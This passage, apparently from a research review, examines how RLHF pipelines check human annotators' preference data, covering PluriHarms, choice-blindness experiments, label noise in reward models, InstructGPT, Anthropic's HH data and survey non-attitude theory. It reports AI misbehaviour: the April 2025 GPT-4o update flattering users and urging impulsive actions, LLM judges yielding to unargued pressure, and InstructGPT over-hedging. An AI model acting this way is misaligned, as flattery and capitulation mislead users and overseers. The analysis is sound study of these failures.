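To find out whether inconsistent annotators affect pooled results, Ghafouri and colleagues needed a score for each person, and seven pairs of requests were too few to provide one. They devised an "inconsistency ratio" instead. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms requests into 36 harm themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each annotator and each theme in which that person had rated at least five requests, they then calculated

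inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / average variance of the same annotator's ratings over random sets of requests of the same size

A ratio well below 1 means an annotator's ratings vary less within a theme than overall. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as evidence of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. Annotators' average ratios were mostly below 1, and there was no separate group of bad annotators.

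However, the ratio never compares two ratings of the same request, and requests on one theme can differ greatly in harm. Li and colleagues drew the requests from eleven intended levels of harm, so a good annotator's ratings should vary within a theme.

Take an annotator who follows severity closely and rates the requests in a theme at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, in equal numbers. The mean is 50 and the variance is

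(40² + 20² + 0² + 20² + 40²) / 5 = 800

If this annotator's other ratings are equally spread out, their variance is also 800 and the ratio is about 1. The annotator might give exactly the same ratings next week, but still gets the same score as someone with no stable preferences.

A second annotator looks only at the topic and rates every request in the theme 85. Across the whole dataset, this annotator rates half of the requests 85 and the other half 15. The variance within the theme is 0 and the overall variance is 35² = 1,225, so the ratio is 0. By this measure, the second annotator is more consistent than the first, despite ignoring severity.

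The same weakness affects the claim that inconsistent annotators are more permissive. Annotators with ratios below the median gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than those above it, and the correlation between a person's ratio and mean rating was −0.65. But strict annotators might have low ratios only because the scale stops at 100. Suppose half of the requests belong to a serious theme and should be rated 50, 70 and 90, in equal numbers, while the other half should be rated 10, 30 and 50. An annotator who gives exactly these ratings has a ratio of about 0.4. A stricter one who adds 40 points to every rating, up to the maximum, gives 90, 100 and 100 within the theme and has a ratio of about 0.07, though both might be perfectly stable. Nobody has shown that this effect or judging by topic produces the correlation in PluriHarms, but either could, and the ratio cannot distinguish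 them from real differences in stability.

In a statistical model of 2,216 ratios from 97 annotators, the ratio varied more between themes (variance 0.036) than between annotators (0.008). Age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted the ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency depends on how people respond to particular subjects. But the same pattern would appear if some themes contained a wider range of severity than others, because a wider range raises everybody's ratio.

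### How many harm labels change

The paper's best-known result is that removing highly inconsistent annotators changes the majority harm label of 18.6% of the requests. The detailed results in the appendix do not support this number. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and took the majority view on whether each request was harmful, with 50 on the scale as the dividing line. They drew first from all the annotators, then from the more consistent half (those with lower ratios), and then from the less consistent half. Compared with the full pool, the more consistent half gave a different label to 17 requests, and the less consistent half to 11.

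Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the label on 11.3% of the 150 requests, and removing the consistent ones changed it on 7.3%. Only the sum matches the published 18.6%, so the headline figure seems to add the two effects together, although a developer would never remove both groups. The filter that the paper proposes changed about one label in nine, rather than "nearly one prompt in five".

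Filtering out one half of the pool shifts average ratings by about 6.6 points, not by more than 13 as the abstract says. The larger figure is the gap between the two halves' averages. Because the halves are equal in size, the full pool's average lies midway between them.

Even the figure of 11.3% is hard to interpret, because Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many labels would change if half of the annotators were removed at random. If 52 of 100 annotators consider a request harmful, more than a quarter of random samples of 50 of them will have a majority who don't. PluriHarms probably contains many such close cases, because Li and colleagues aimed 64% of the requests at the three middle levels of harm. The filter would probably change far fewer labels among ordinary requests, most of which are presumably harmless.

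However, the 13-point gap between the halves is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is more than five times its standard error. The two groups do rate harm differently, so a developer who blocks requests above a fixed rating would get different results from each group's ratings. It is still unclear whether the annotators with lower ratios are more reliable or just stricter.

### Asking the same people again

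Direct retests would settle much of this question, but few exist. In the small three-day retest for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 68% of choices matched overall. Where annotators had first expressed more than a slight preference, 34 of 46 choices (74%) matched, so even clearer preferences changed about a quarter of the time.

We can turn a rate like this into a rough error rate. Suppose that people have a settled preference on every pair but choose against it with probability e. Two choices then match if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

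(1 − e)² + e²

Setting this equal to 0.68 gives e = 0.2, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. One choice in five would then go against the person's own preference. The calculation assumes everyone has a preference and all pairs are equally difficult, and with ten participants it is only an illustration.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests its models only on pairs where a participant had called one answer "much better". It therefore checks the reliability of its data before using it, in line with the priority claim. The drawback is that the test excludes close comparisons, where a model may well perform worst.

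Other kinds of judgement can be much more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of answers on a five-point scale and saw some pairs again after a substantial delay, in reverse order. Each person's ratings were highly stable, but different people agreed only weakly about similarity in meaning. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.33 for meaning and 0.61 for form. The annotators may have interpreted "similar in meaning" differently.

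### Choices that change without anyone noticing

Wu's swapping experiment tested something other than stability over time. Its method comes from a psychology experiment in which people chose between photographs of two faces. The researchers secretly swapped the photographs and asked participants to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and some gave detailed reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

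In Wu's version, 50 people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from a public preference dataset. After some of the choices, participants saw the chosen answer by itself on a new page and were asked to give a reason for choosing it. For four of the 20 pairs, the page instead showed the rejected answer, under a heading that identified it as their choice. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 objected to none.

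The missed swaps don't show that the participants had no preference, because nobody chose again between the same two answers. Wu leaves that retest to future work. Participants had to recognise an unfamiliar text from memory, without the other answer to compare it with, on a site they had little reason to distrust. Someone may sincerely prefer one of two news reports but be unable to say a minute later which sentences it contained.

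The written reasons suggest that some people remembered something about their original answers. In 69 of the 200 cases, the reason matched the answer the participant had originally chosen rather than the one on the screen. One person, for example, praised details about what Columbus wanted, which appeared only in the original choice. In 42 cases the reason matched the swapped answer, and in 71 it was too vague to match either. Nine people who never objected to a swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so some participants noticed a swap without objecting.

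The 42 cases are a problem for developers who ask annotators to explain their choices as a quality check. People explained, apparently sincerely, why they preferred an answer they had rejected, and the reasons they gave after unnoticed swaps were indistinguishable from genuine ones in length and timing. The experiment also suggests that annotators would rarely catch a software error that recorded the wrong answer. But the 91% is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong, because in normal annotation the system stores the answer the annotator selected.

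The participants' choices matched those already in the dataset only 56% of the time, when random choices would match about 50% of the time. The low agreement could reflect weak preferences, different tastes or different ideas of a good answer, and one choice per person is not enough to tell these apart.

Wu also tested fifteen language models as possible replacements for human judges, though newer models have since overtaken them. Each model chose between two answers and gave its reasons, and Wu then calmly referred to the other answer as the model's choice. Nine models accepted this false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. The models had an easier task than the people, because their earlier reply was still in their input. When the models first gave only a choice, without reasons, four of the fifteen accepted the false statement significantly more often, and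 for one of these the rate rose from 1.5% to 52%.

Open pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, Wu correctly told the model which answer it had chosen, but added, without giving any argument, that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the thirteen models with usable results, the median rate of giving in was 91%. If the instructions to a panel of such models suggest a favoured answer, many of the models may shift towards it, and pooling their verdicts would not remove this shared error.

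### What wrong labels do to a reward model

To measure the effect of wrong labels, Wu trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on about 160,000 human comparisons, after reversing a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. For each pair in a separate test set, Wu measured the reward gap, which is the reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. According to a curve fitted to the results, the average gap halves when 16% of the labels are reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. The 20% error rate from the small retest falls between these figures, but it is not directly comparable with them because Wu added errors to labels that already contained some.

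Accuracy, the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, hardly changed. For the smaller model, it dropped by less than one percentage point when 10% of the labels were reversed and by 4.5 points when 30% were. A developer who looks only at accuracy could easily miss the problem.

The Bradley–Terry model helps to explain the difference. Suppose annotators choose A over B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. If 20% of the labels are randomly reversed, the share for A becomes

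0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 27% ≈ 64%

The fitted difference drops from 1 to about 0.57, but A remains ahead and, with enough data, stays ahead until half of the labels are reversed. Random errors therefore shrink the gaps between answers well before they change the order.

Smaller gaps can still lead to worse choices, because other errors in the reward model outweigh them more easily. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 requests and used the damaged reward models to select the best. The benefit of choosing from more answers shrank as the share of reversed labels grew, and it disappeared at 50%, even though the damaged models' scores for the selected answers kept rising. Wu measured quality with a reward model trained on the original labels, so the test could not detect errors already in those labels.

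Which labels were wrong also made a large difference. Reversing the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. People are probably least consistent on the close pairs. However, Wu reversed all the close pairs, while annotators with no preference would choose the original label about half the time. The result is therefore a better guide to the effect of a systematic fault in the annotation task than to the effect of annotators having no preference.

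## What RLHF pipelines check before pooling annotators' choices

Developers who never ask an annotator the same question twice can still check the work in other ways, such as giving screening tests or measuring how often annotators agree. Whether these checks are evidence of validity depends on what the annotators are meant to do.

### Three roles for an annotator

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgement by answering as the designers would if they had time to review every case. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority of their own, so that their choices count because of who made them, as votes do. Coyne thinks annotators could have such authority only as a random or representative group, and probably only if the developer has agreed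 to accept the group's decisions.

| Role | Example | What makes the judgements valid | How to pool them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | They match what the designers would have chosen | Majority vote |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this dose of medication correct? | They match the fact | Majority vote |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat this word from a song? | Together they reflect the spread of opinion | Percentages |
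| Authority | Should the chatbot take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | The group is representative and free to decide | Depends on what is fair |

Each role calls for different checks. If annotators are extending the designers' judgement, the obvious test is whether they give the designers' answers. That test does not work if they are meant to represent the public, because removing everyone who disagrees with the designers would leave a pool that represents only the designers. Agreement between annotators is some evidence that they are following a single standard, so Coyne accepts it as a check for the designers' judgement and for facts. He rejects it for community views and for authority, where the developer may need to know about disagreement.

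The roles also affect where Ghafouri and colleagues' requirement that annotators have preferences of their own applies. An annotator who is indifferent between an excited tone and a neutral one can still know which the company wants, and someone can check a dose without preferring either answer. Missing preferences are a serious problem when developers treat choices as evidence of what people like. It is less clear whether they are a problem when choices carry authority, since elections count the votes of people who have no real opinion.

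Coyne applies the distinction to published pipelines. He classes OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), a forerunner of ChatGPT, as extension, because its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. He classes Anthropic's first helpfulness and harmlessness data (2022) as evidence, along with DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, whose annotators judged whether answers broke rules such as a ban on giving financial advice. One of his examples of authority is jury learning, a 2022 method that models each annotator separately and lets the developer choose which groups decide, and in what proportions. This example does not fit his own conditions well, because a jury that the developer picks is not random and may not be representative.

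### What the usual checks can detect

| Check | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Screening test | People who misunderstand the guidelines or lack the skill | Lapses after hiring; missing opinions on the real items |
| Gold-standard items, which have a known answer | Carelessness and misunderstanding, including errors that most annotators share | Mistakes in the answer key; anything about questions with no correct answer |
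| Agreement between annotators | Careless work, conflicting readings and conflicting tastes, without telling them apart | Errors that the annotators share |
| Agreement with researchers | Departures from the researchers' standard | Faults in that standard |
| Repeated items | Unstable answers | Stable misreadings and stable bias |
| Rubric, a list of specific criteria | Which part of a judgement people disagree about | Anything important that the list leaves out |

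### InstructGPT and agreement with researchers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI chose about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive texts and ranked answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers scored out of 7. Finally, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The researchers set rough pass marks of 75% agreement and a writing score of 6, but made the final choice subjectively.

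The contractors who passed the screening test agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A separate group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the test, agreed on 77.3%. Screening for agreement with researchers therefore produced no visible gain in agreement between annotators, though the unscreened group's higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that its judgement was better.

An agreement rate of 72.6% is hard to turn into an error rate. Annotators would agree about that often if they shared the same preferences but chose against them 16% of the time, or if nobody made mistakes but 16% of people had the opposite preference on each comparison. Agreement couldn't be measured for most of the training data because, to save money, only one contractor labelled each comparison.

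The choice of construct raises a bigger difficulty. Contractors had to infer what the user wanted, but customers had written about 80% of the requests used to train the reward model, and the contractors could not see what the answers were for. The researchers were presumably guessing too, so agreement between the two groups doesn't show that either guessed correctly. Coyne advises designers who want to follow something other than their own opinion to select annotators who are good at following it, rather than those who agree with the designers.

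The team did act on one problem of this kind. At first, contractors marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. The team replaced the label with narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. This is close to what the priority claim requires, since the team noticed that annotators couldn't judge the construct and changed the question. However, an answer may be harmful in a way that none of the questions covers.

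The instructions also seem to have introduced an error. InstructGPT learned to hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because contractors were supposed to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. If so, the contractors shared the error, and it could not be detected from the agreement figures.

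Training and testing did not measure the same thing. While producing training data, contractors put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the researchers really cared about. The researchers knew about this mismatch and left the difficult design decisions for later. A contractor who followed the training instructions perfectly would therefore have passed every check while putting helpfulness above the qualities the researchers cared about.

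### What a majority vote adds

Researchers' own labels are an imperfect standard for checking annotators' labels. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) compared annotators' and researchers' choices between summaries of the same text. On one set of comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. On another set, taking the most common of three annotators' labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

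A simple model predicts almost exactly this gain. Suppose annotators and researchers each pick the better summary with probability p, independently of one another. Agreement of 72% then requires

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.72

which gives p ≈ 0.83. A majority of three such annotators is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.92. It should therefore agree with a researcher about 78% of the time (0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17). Even a perfect label would agree with a researcher only 83% of the time.

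Voting would have helped less if the annotators had shared a bias that the researchers lacked. The close fit is therefore some evidence, though from only one figure, that the two groups were following the same standard. But the fit would be just as close if 17% of people had the opposite taste on each pair, and it would not reveal an error that both groups shared.

### Anthropic and the wisdom of the crowd

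Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic checked much less beforehand for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two replies, largely by their own idea of what that meant. The researchers identified the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced some 80% of the data, and judged them mainly on how varied and sophisticated their conversations were. They did not filter workers by agreement. They hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make the data as useful as a smaller dataset with stricter checks.

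Unusually for crowd work, each worker judged replies in their own conversation, so no item had repeated judgements to average. Any pooling happened inside the reward model, as it learned what similar choices had in common.

Good writing is only an indirect sign of good judgement. In a later check on about 320 comparisons, crowdworkers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. But unlike the researchers and most of OpenAI's contractors, the workers had written the messages themselves and knew what they were asking for, so when a worker and a researcher disagreed about which reply was more helpful, the worker may well have been right.

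The workers were well placed to judge whether a reply gave them what they wanted, but badly placed to judge whether it was true. They often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work, and the researchers had not expected them to do much fact-checking. Gold-standard items with broken links would have exposed this quickly, but measuring agreement between workers would not have exposed it if most of them never clicked the links. The case supports Coyne's main recommendation, to split annotation into separate qualities and give each its own pipeline.

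The pooled result was better than one might expect from the 63%. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, and it chose the better reply in 86% of a set of test comparisons with known answers. Pooling had apparently removed some of the workers' individual noise. The model's most confident mistakes all concerned honesty. In the worst, it strongly preferred a fluent but subtly wrong account of US presidential elections to a reply that admitted not knowing. The researchers think the model may have erred partly because people had written these replies, whereas it had been trained on replies written by models. Still, one would expect this error from annotators who rarely check facts. The researchers found it with gold-standard items, but they used those items to test the reward model after pooling, not to test the workers.

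Checks on individual choices could not reveal a gap in the data on harm. Workers tried to provoke harmful replies and then picked the more harmful of two, so even if they always chose correctly, the data contained little guidance on what a very good reply to a harmful request looks like. Early models learned to recommend therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. When the team asked for the less harmful reply instead, some workers found it confusing to choose harmless replies while trying to provoke harmful ones, and made mistakes. The researchers planned to reduce this measurement artifact with clearer instructions.

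### Why annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement by reading examples from two datasets: MultiPref, with four annotators for each pair of answers, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. They developed a list of ten causes from 100 disagreements in each dataset, and three of the researchers then classified 50 more from each. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a disagreement can have several causes.

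| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals: the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals: comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals: two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
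| Factual and other errors | 14% | 24% |

One user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server in the first person, while the other imitated its command line. Both readings are reasonable, so careful annotators could disagree. Another user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from underspecified tasks or response style, and reflect individual tastes rather than annotators' errors.

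The evidence that the responses differed in style is stronger than the evidence that the annotators differed in taste. Nobody asked the annotators for their reasons or showed them the pairs again. If two annotators had no view about the necklaces and clicked at random, they would disagree half of the time, and a researcher reading the pair would still see a large difference in length. To attribute the disagreement to length, one would need to know how often annotators agreed about pairs with equally large differences in length. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other when classifying the same examples (a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

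Even so, the list shows why agreement is a poor filter. HelpSteer2's publishers had left out items with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues put them back, raising the total from about 10,000 pairs to 12,000. Leaving such items out may be sensible if annotators are applying a single standard to new cases, but if their choices are evidence of what users like, it removes the cases on which users differ most.

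Ordinary reward models lose this information even when the divisive pairs are kept. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small reward gaps could identify strongly divisive pairs, since one would expect a model to give two answers similar rewards when people are split between them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, the standard models they trained scored between 0.44 and 0.49, whether they used every label or only the majority's. Their own models, which predict the spread of opinion as well as the average, scored between 0.58 and 0.65. A language model acting as judge was no better at recognising a split, since it named a winner in 74% of MultiPref's divisive pairs and 73% of those with a clear human preference.

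### What laboratories disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Few later reports are nearly as detailed as the 2022 papers. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba had published about six families of models, up to GPT-5 in August 2025. For three of the families, the early reports were informative, but the published detail then declined sharply or stopped.

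Since the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI has disclosed nothing more in these reports about how it hires, selects or prepares annotators. Google does not describe how annotators for its Gemini models were trained or screened, and it gives no information about annotators for Gemma. In 2023, Meta described tests of reading, writing and understanding of the guidelines for Llama 2, but these may have applied only to people who wrote example answers, and its later reports add nothing. Alibaba lists six criteria for labelling data for Qwen 2.5, including truthfulness and conciseness, but does not say who applied them. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic states that outside platforms manage the workers who choose between outputs, but it does not give agreement rates or describe any screening.

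Chalkidis asked about screening and filtering but not about repeated items, which none of the passages he quotes mention. The section on crowd workers in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 is less than a page long, which leaves little room for the kind of detail that Ouyang and colleagues gave.

Companies may run thorough checks without publishing them. They may also depend less on annotators than they once did, since Meta reported that models had generated most of Llama 3's training data. But outsiders cannot tell from these documents whether the judgements behind a current model passed any test of validity.

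### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published much more than usual because one of its updates failed. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, among other things. The update it discusses added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-up shows only that the user was pleased, which may be because the answer agreed with them. The signal still looked like a useful measure of whether an answer had served the user, because a thumbs-down usually means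 that something has gone wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that this kind of feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

OpenAI blames the feedback buttons only in part. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who compared it with the existing version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they mostly mentioned tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided that the users' approval outweighed the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

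The user trial was a weak check because OpenAI compared versions partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also used in training. If those ratings favour flattery, training on them makes a model more flattering, and the flattery then looks like an improvement in the trial.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials looked good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, and in some cases let volunteers try models early. In a shorter account a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That changes the construct being measured, because an answer that pleases someone today may leave them worse off in a month.

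A validity check that tested consistency before training probably would not have caught the problem. Someone who enjoys praise is likely to approve of it again next week, and by the standards of Ghafouri and colleagues this is a genuine preference. A comparison with an outside standard would have had a better chance. OpenAI could have asked trained reviewers to mark which answers in a rated sample endorsed a mistaken belief or a bad plan, then checked whether those answers earned more thumbs-up than franker ones. Somebody would first have had to suspect flattery, but the company had already discussed that risk.

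Such a check might have revealed the direction of the bias but not its effect, which depended on the signal's weight in the total reward. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 2 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 3 points higher. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 30%, the frank answer scores 0.5 points higher overall (0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3). If it has a weight of 50%, the flattering answer scores 0.5 points higher. The thumbs signal is equally biased in both cases, so a developer who examined it alone could not tell which answer the combined reward would favour.

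Training also changes the answers being scored. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into two halves, fitted a reward model to each, and trained a language model against one of them. At first the two reward models gave similar scores, but as training went on, the one used for training began to give higher scores than the other. A reward model that works well on ordinary answers may therefore fail on answers that a language model learns to write to raise its score. Even this test would probably have missed the flattery, because both halves of the thumbs data would have favoured it.

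The most direct safeguard would have been to measure sycophancy in the trained model after pooling but before release, one of the tests OpenAI said it was adding.

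## Opinion surveys: missing opinions or poor questions

When people answer the same survey question differently two years later, they may never have had an opinion, or the question may have been too vague to measure the one they had. Political scientists have argued over these explanations since the 1960s, and Ghafouri and colleagues took the idea of a non-attitude from that dispute. Several attempts to settle it have relied on averaging answers over many questions or many people.

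### Fixed opinions and coin tosses

Researchers at the University of Michigan asked the same American voters the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Philip Converse, a political scientist there, analysed the answers in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Loyalty to a political party was far more stable than opinion on any policy.

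Answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the answers four years apart would have matched less well. Converse therefore proposed that some people hold a fixed opinion and the rest answer at random. For example, if 30% of people have a fixed opinion and 70% toss a coin, 65% will take the same side both times.

Converse tested the model on a question about whether the government should leave industries such as electric power and housing to private business. Under the model, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 must be answering at random, so their 1958 answer should not help to predict their 1960 answer. Those who stayed on the same side are a mixture of people with fixed opinions and people who happened to give the same random answer twice. The model predicted a correlation between the 1958 and 1960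 answers of 0 for those who switched and 0.47 for those who did not, and the actual figures were 0.004 and 0.49. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) Converse estimated that fewer than one voter in five had a real opinion on this question. The model fitted other questions less well, which he attributed to a small group of people who had genuinely changed their minds.

Converse also considered whether the questions were bad. He found that people who had raised a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave substantially more stable answers on it than the public as a whole, with correlations that began to approach the figure for party loyalty. The same question could therefore work well for people who cared about the subject. He concluded that analysts should set aside people who did not, instead of assuming that everybody has a position.

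### Vague questions

In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) reached almost the opposite conclusion from the same interviews. In his model, everyone has an opinion, and each answer combines that opinion with an error caused by vague questions and answer options. He attributed nearly all the inconsistency in the answers to this vagueness.

Achen also tested whether the errors were concentrated among particular kinds of people, as one would expect if the uninformed were answering at random. He found that they were not, and that people differed only slightly in how well they seemed to understand the questions. He also pointed out that members of Congress and the public had answered differently worded questions, which weakened Converse's finding that the members' opinions fitted together better.

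A simplified version of this kind of correction shows both how it works and where it can go wrong. Let R be the reliability of a single answer, and let s be the correlation between people's true opinions at one interview and the next. Answers from neighbouring interviews then have a correlation of R × s, and answers from the first and third have a correlation of R × s × s. Multiplying the two neighbouring correlations and dividing by the third leaves only R:

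R = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) / r₁₃

If all three correlations are 0.4, then R is 0.4 and s is 1. An analyst would conclude that everybody's opinion is perfectly stable and that all the instability in their answers is error. But a population in which 40% have fixed opinions and 60% answer by tossing a coin also produces three correlations of 0.4. Applying the formula to that population would imply that everyone has a stable opinion, although most have none. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) point out in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”* that such models treat noise from any source as measurement error.

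### How many interviews it takes

The two accounts are hard to tell apart even with perfect data. Suppose a yes-or-no question divides opinion evenly, and the same people's answers in any two interviews have a correlation of 0.4. In Converse's account, 40% of people have a fixed opinion and 60% toss a coin. In Achen's, everyone has a fixed opinion, but answers have a reliability of only 0.4, so people give the answer that matches their opinion about 82% of the time.

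| Interviews | Pattern of answers | 40% fixed, 60% coin toss | Everyone fixed, 82% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Same answer both times | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | Same answer all three times | 55% | 55% |
| 4 | Same answer all four times | 47.5% | 44.5% |
| 4 | Three answers one way, one the other | 30% | 42% |
| 4 | Two answers each way | 22.5% | 13.5% |

Two interviews cannot distinguish the two accounts, and under these assumptions neither can three. In Converse's test, both accounts predict a correlation of 0 among people who switched answers between the first two interviews and 0.57 among those who did not. The close fit he found was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, although his questions offered more than two answers and his figures do not follow this simple calculation exactly.

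A fourth interview helps distinguish people who answer at random from people whose answers are right 82% of the time. Those who answer at random often give two answers each way, while the others are more likely to give one wrong answer than two. Freeder and colleagues cite two 2001 studies by Jennifer Hill and Hanspeter Kriesi, who fitted models to four rounds of interviews and found patterns that measurement error did not explain well.

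### Mixed considerations

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, doubted both accounts. They objected that nobody had explained what measurement error consisted of, even though it made up half or more of the variation in typical answers. In their view, the term was little more than another name for "unexplained variance". Against Converse, they argued that people who give unstable answers may still have thoughts about the issue.

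Zaller and Feldman give the example of Vincent Sartori, one of 28 people the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild interviewed at length about equality. Sartori could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought the rich were mostly undeserving, but was also angry at people who lived on welfare and refused to work. Zaller calls such thoughts considerations, and people answer from whichever come to mind. He and Feldman assume that most people have considerations on both sides of most issues, and that recent events and earlier questions make some more prominent.

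This fits the moderate movement they found in a 1980 survey. When interviewers asked whether the United States should try hard to get along with Russia, about half of the respondents gave the same answer in January and June, counting "unsure" as an answer. Only 13% switched sides. The rest moved into or out of the middle position or "unsure".

Repeated interviews alone cannot distinguish this account from Achen's. Someone who reports a fixed opinion accurately 82% of the time gives the same pattern of answers as someone for whom 82% of the considerations that come to mind favour one side. But if answers depend on what comes to mind, an earlier question should be able to shift them in a predictable direction. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. When interviewers asked beforehand whether American reporters should be allowed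 into Russia, which most people favoured, the figure rose to 73%. The wording of the question about communist reporters was the same both times, so its vagueness cannot explain the difference.

This is worse than instability for anyone who pools answers, because the earlier question introduces an error that respondents share, and a larger sample would not reduce it.

### Averaging over questions

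Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder revived the case for measurement error in *The Strength of Issues* (2008). They used the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of voter surveys that sometimes reinterviews the same people. They averaged each person's answers to many questions on a broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy. One of their scales combined 25 economic questions from 1992 and 1996. The more questions they averaged, the more stable people's positions became, until they were almost as stable as party loyalty, which has a correlation of roughly 0.75 to 0.85 between interviews. The averages also predicted presidential votes much better than single answers did, and almost as well as party loyalty did. They concluded that most people have stable views on broad issues, and that error in single questions had hidden this stability.

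The rise in stability does not by itself support that conclusion, because Converse's model also predicts it. Score each answer as +1 or −1, and suppose that the 40% with fixed opinions take the same side on every question. Their averages stay at +1 or −1 however many questions there are. The average of ten coin tosses is usually close to 0, with a variance of only 1/10. The correlation between two interviews is therefore

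0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6/10) ≈ 0.87

Achen's account gives the same figure, because averaging ten answers also divides the variance of everyone's errors by ten. The correlation rises from 0.4 to 0.87 under both accounts, but under the other, 60% of people still have no opinion. Averaging moves their scores close to the middle of the scale, where their random answers disturb the correlation less.

The evidence from votes has the same weakness. Suppose people with fixed opinions vote according to them, while the coin-tossers' votes are unrelated to the issue. A single answer then correlates with the vote at 0.40, and an average of ten answers at 0.59. If everyone has an opinion and answers with a reliability of 0.4, averaging improves the prediction by exactly the same proportion.

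The rise does show that people's stable answers have something in common across questions. If people with fixed opinions took unrelated sides on the ten questions, averaging would shrink the real differences between them along with the noise, and the correlation would stay at 0.4. So the results count against Converse's broader claim that most people's opinions on different issues are barely related, but not against his estimate of how many people have no opinion.

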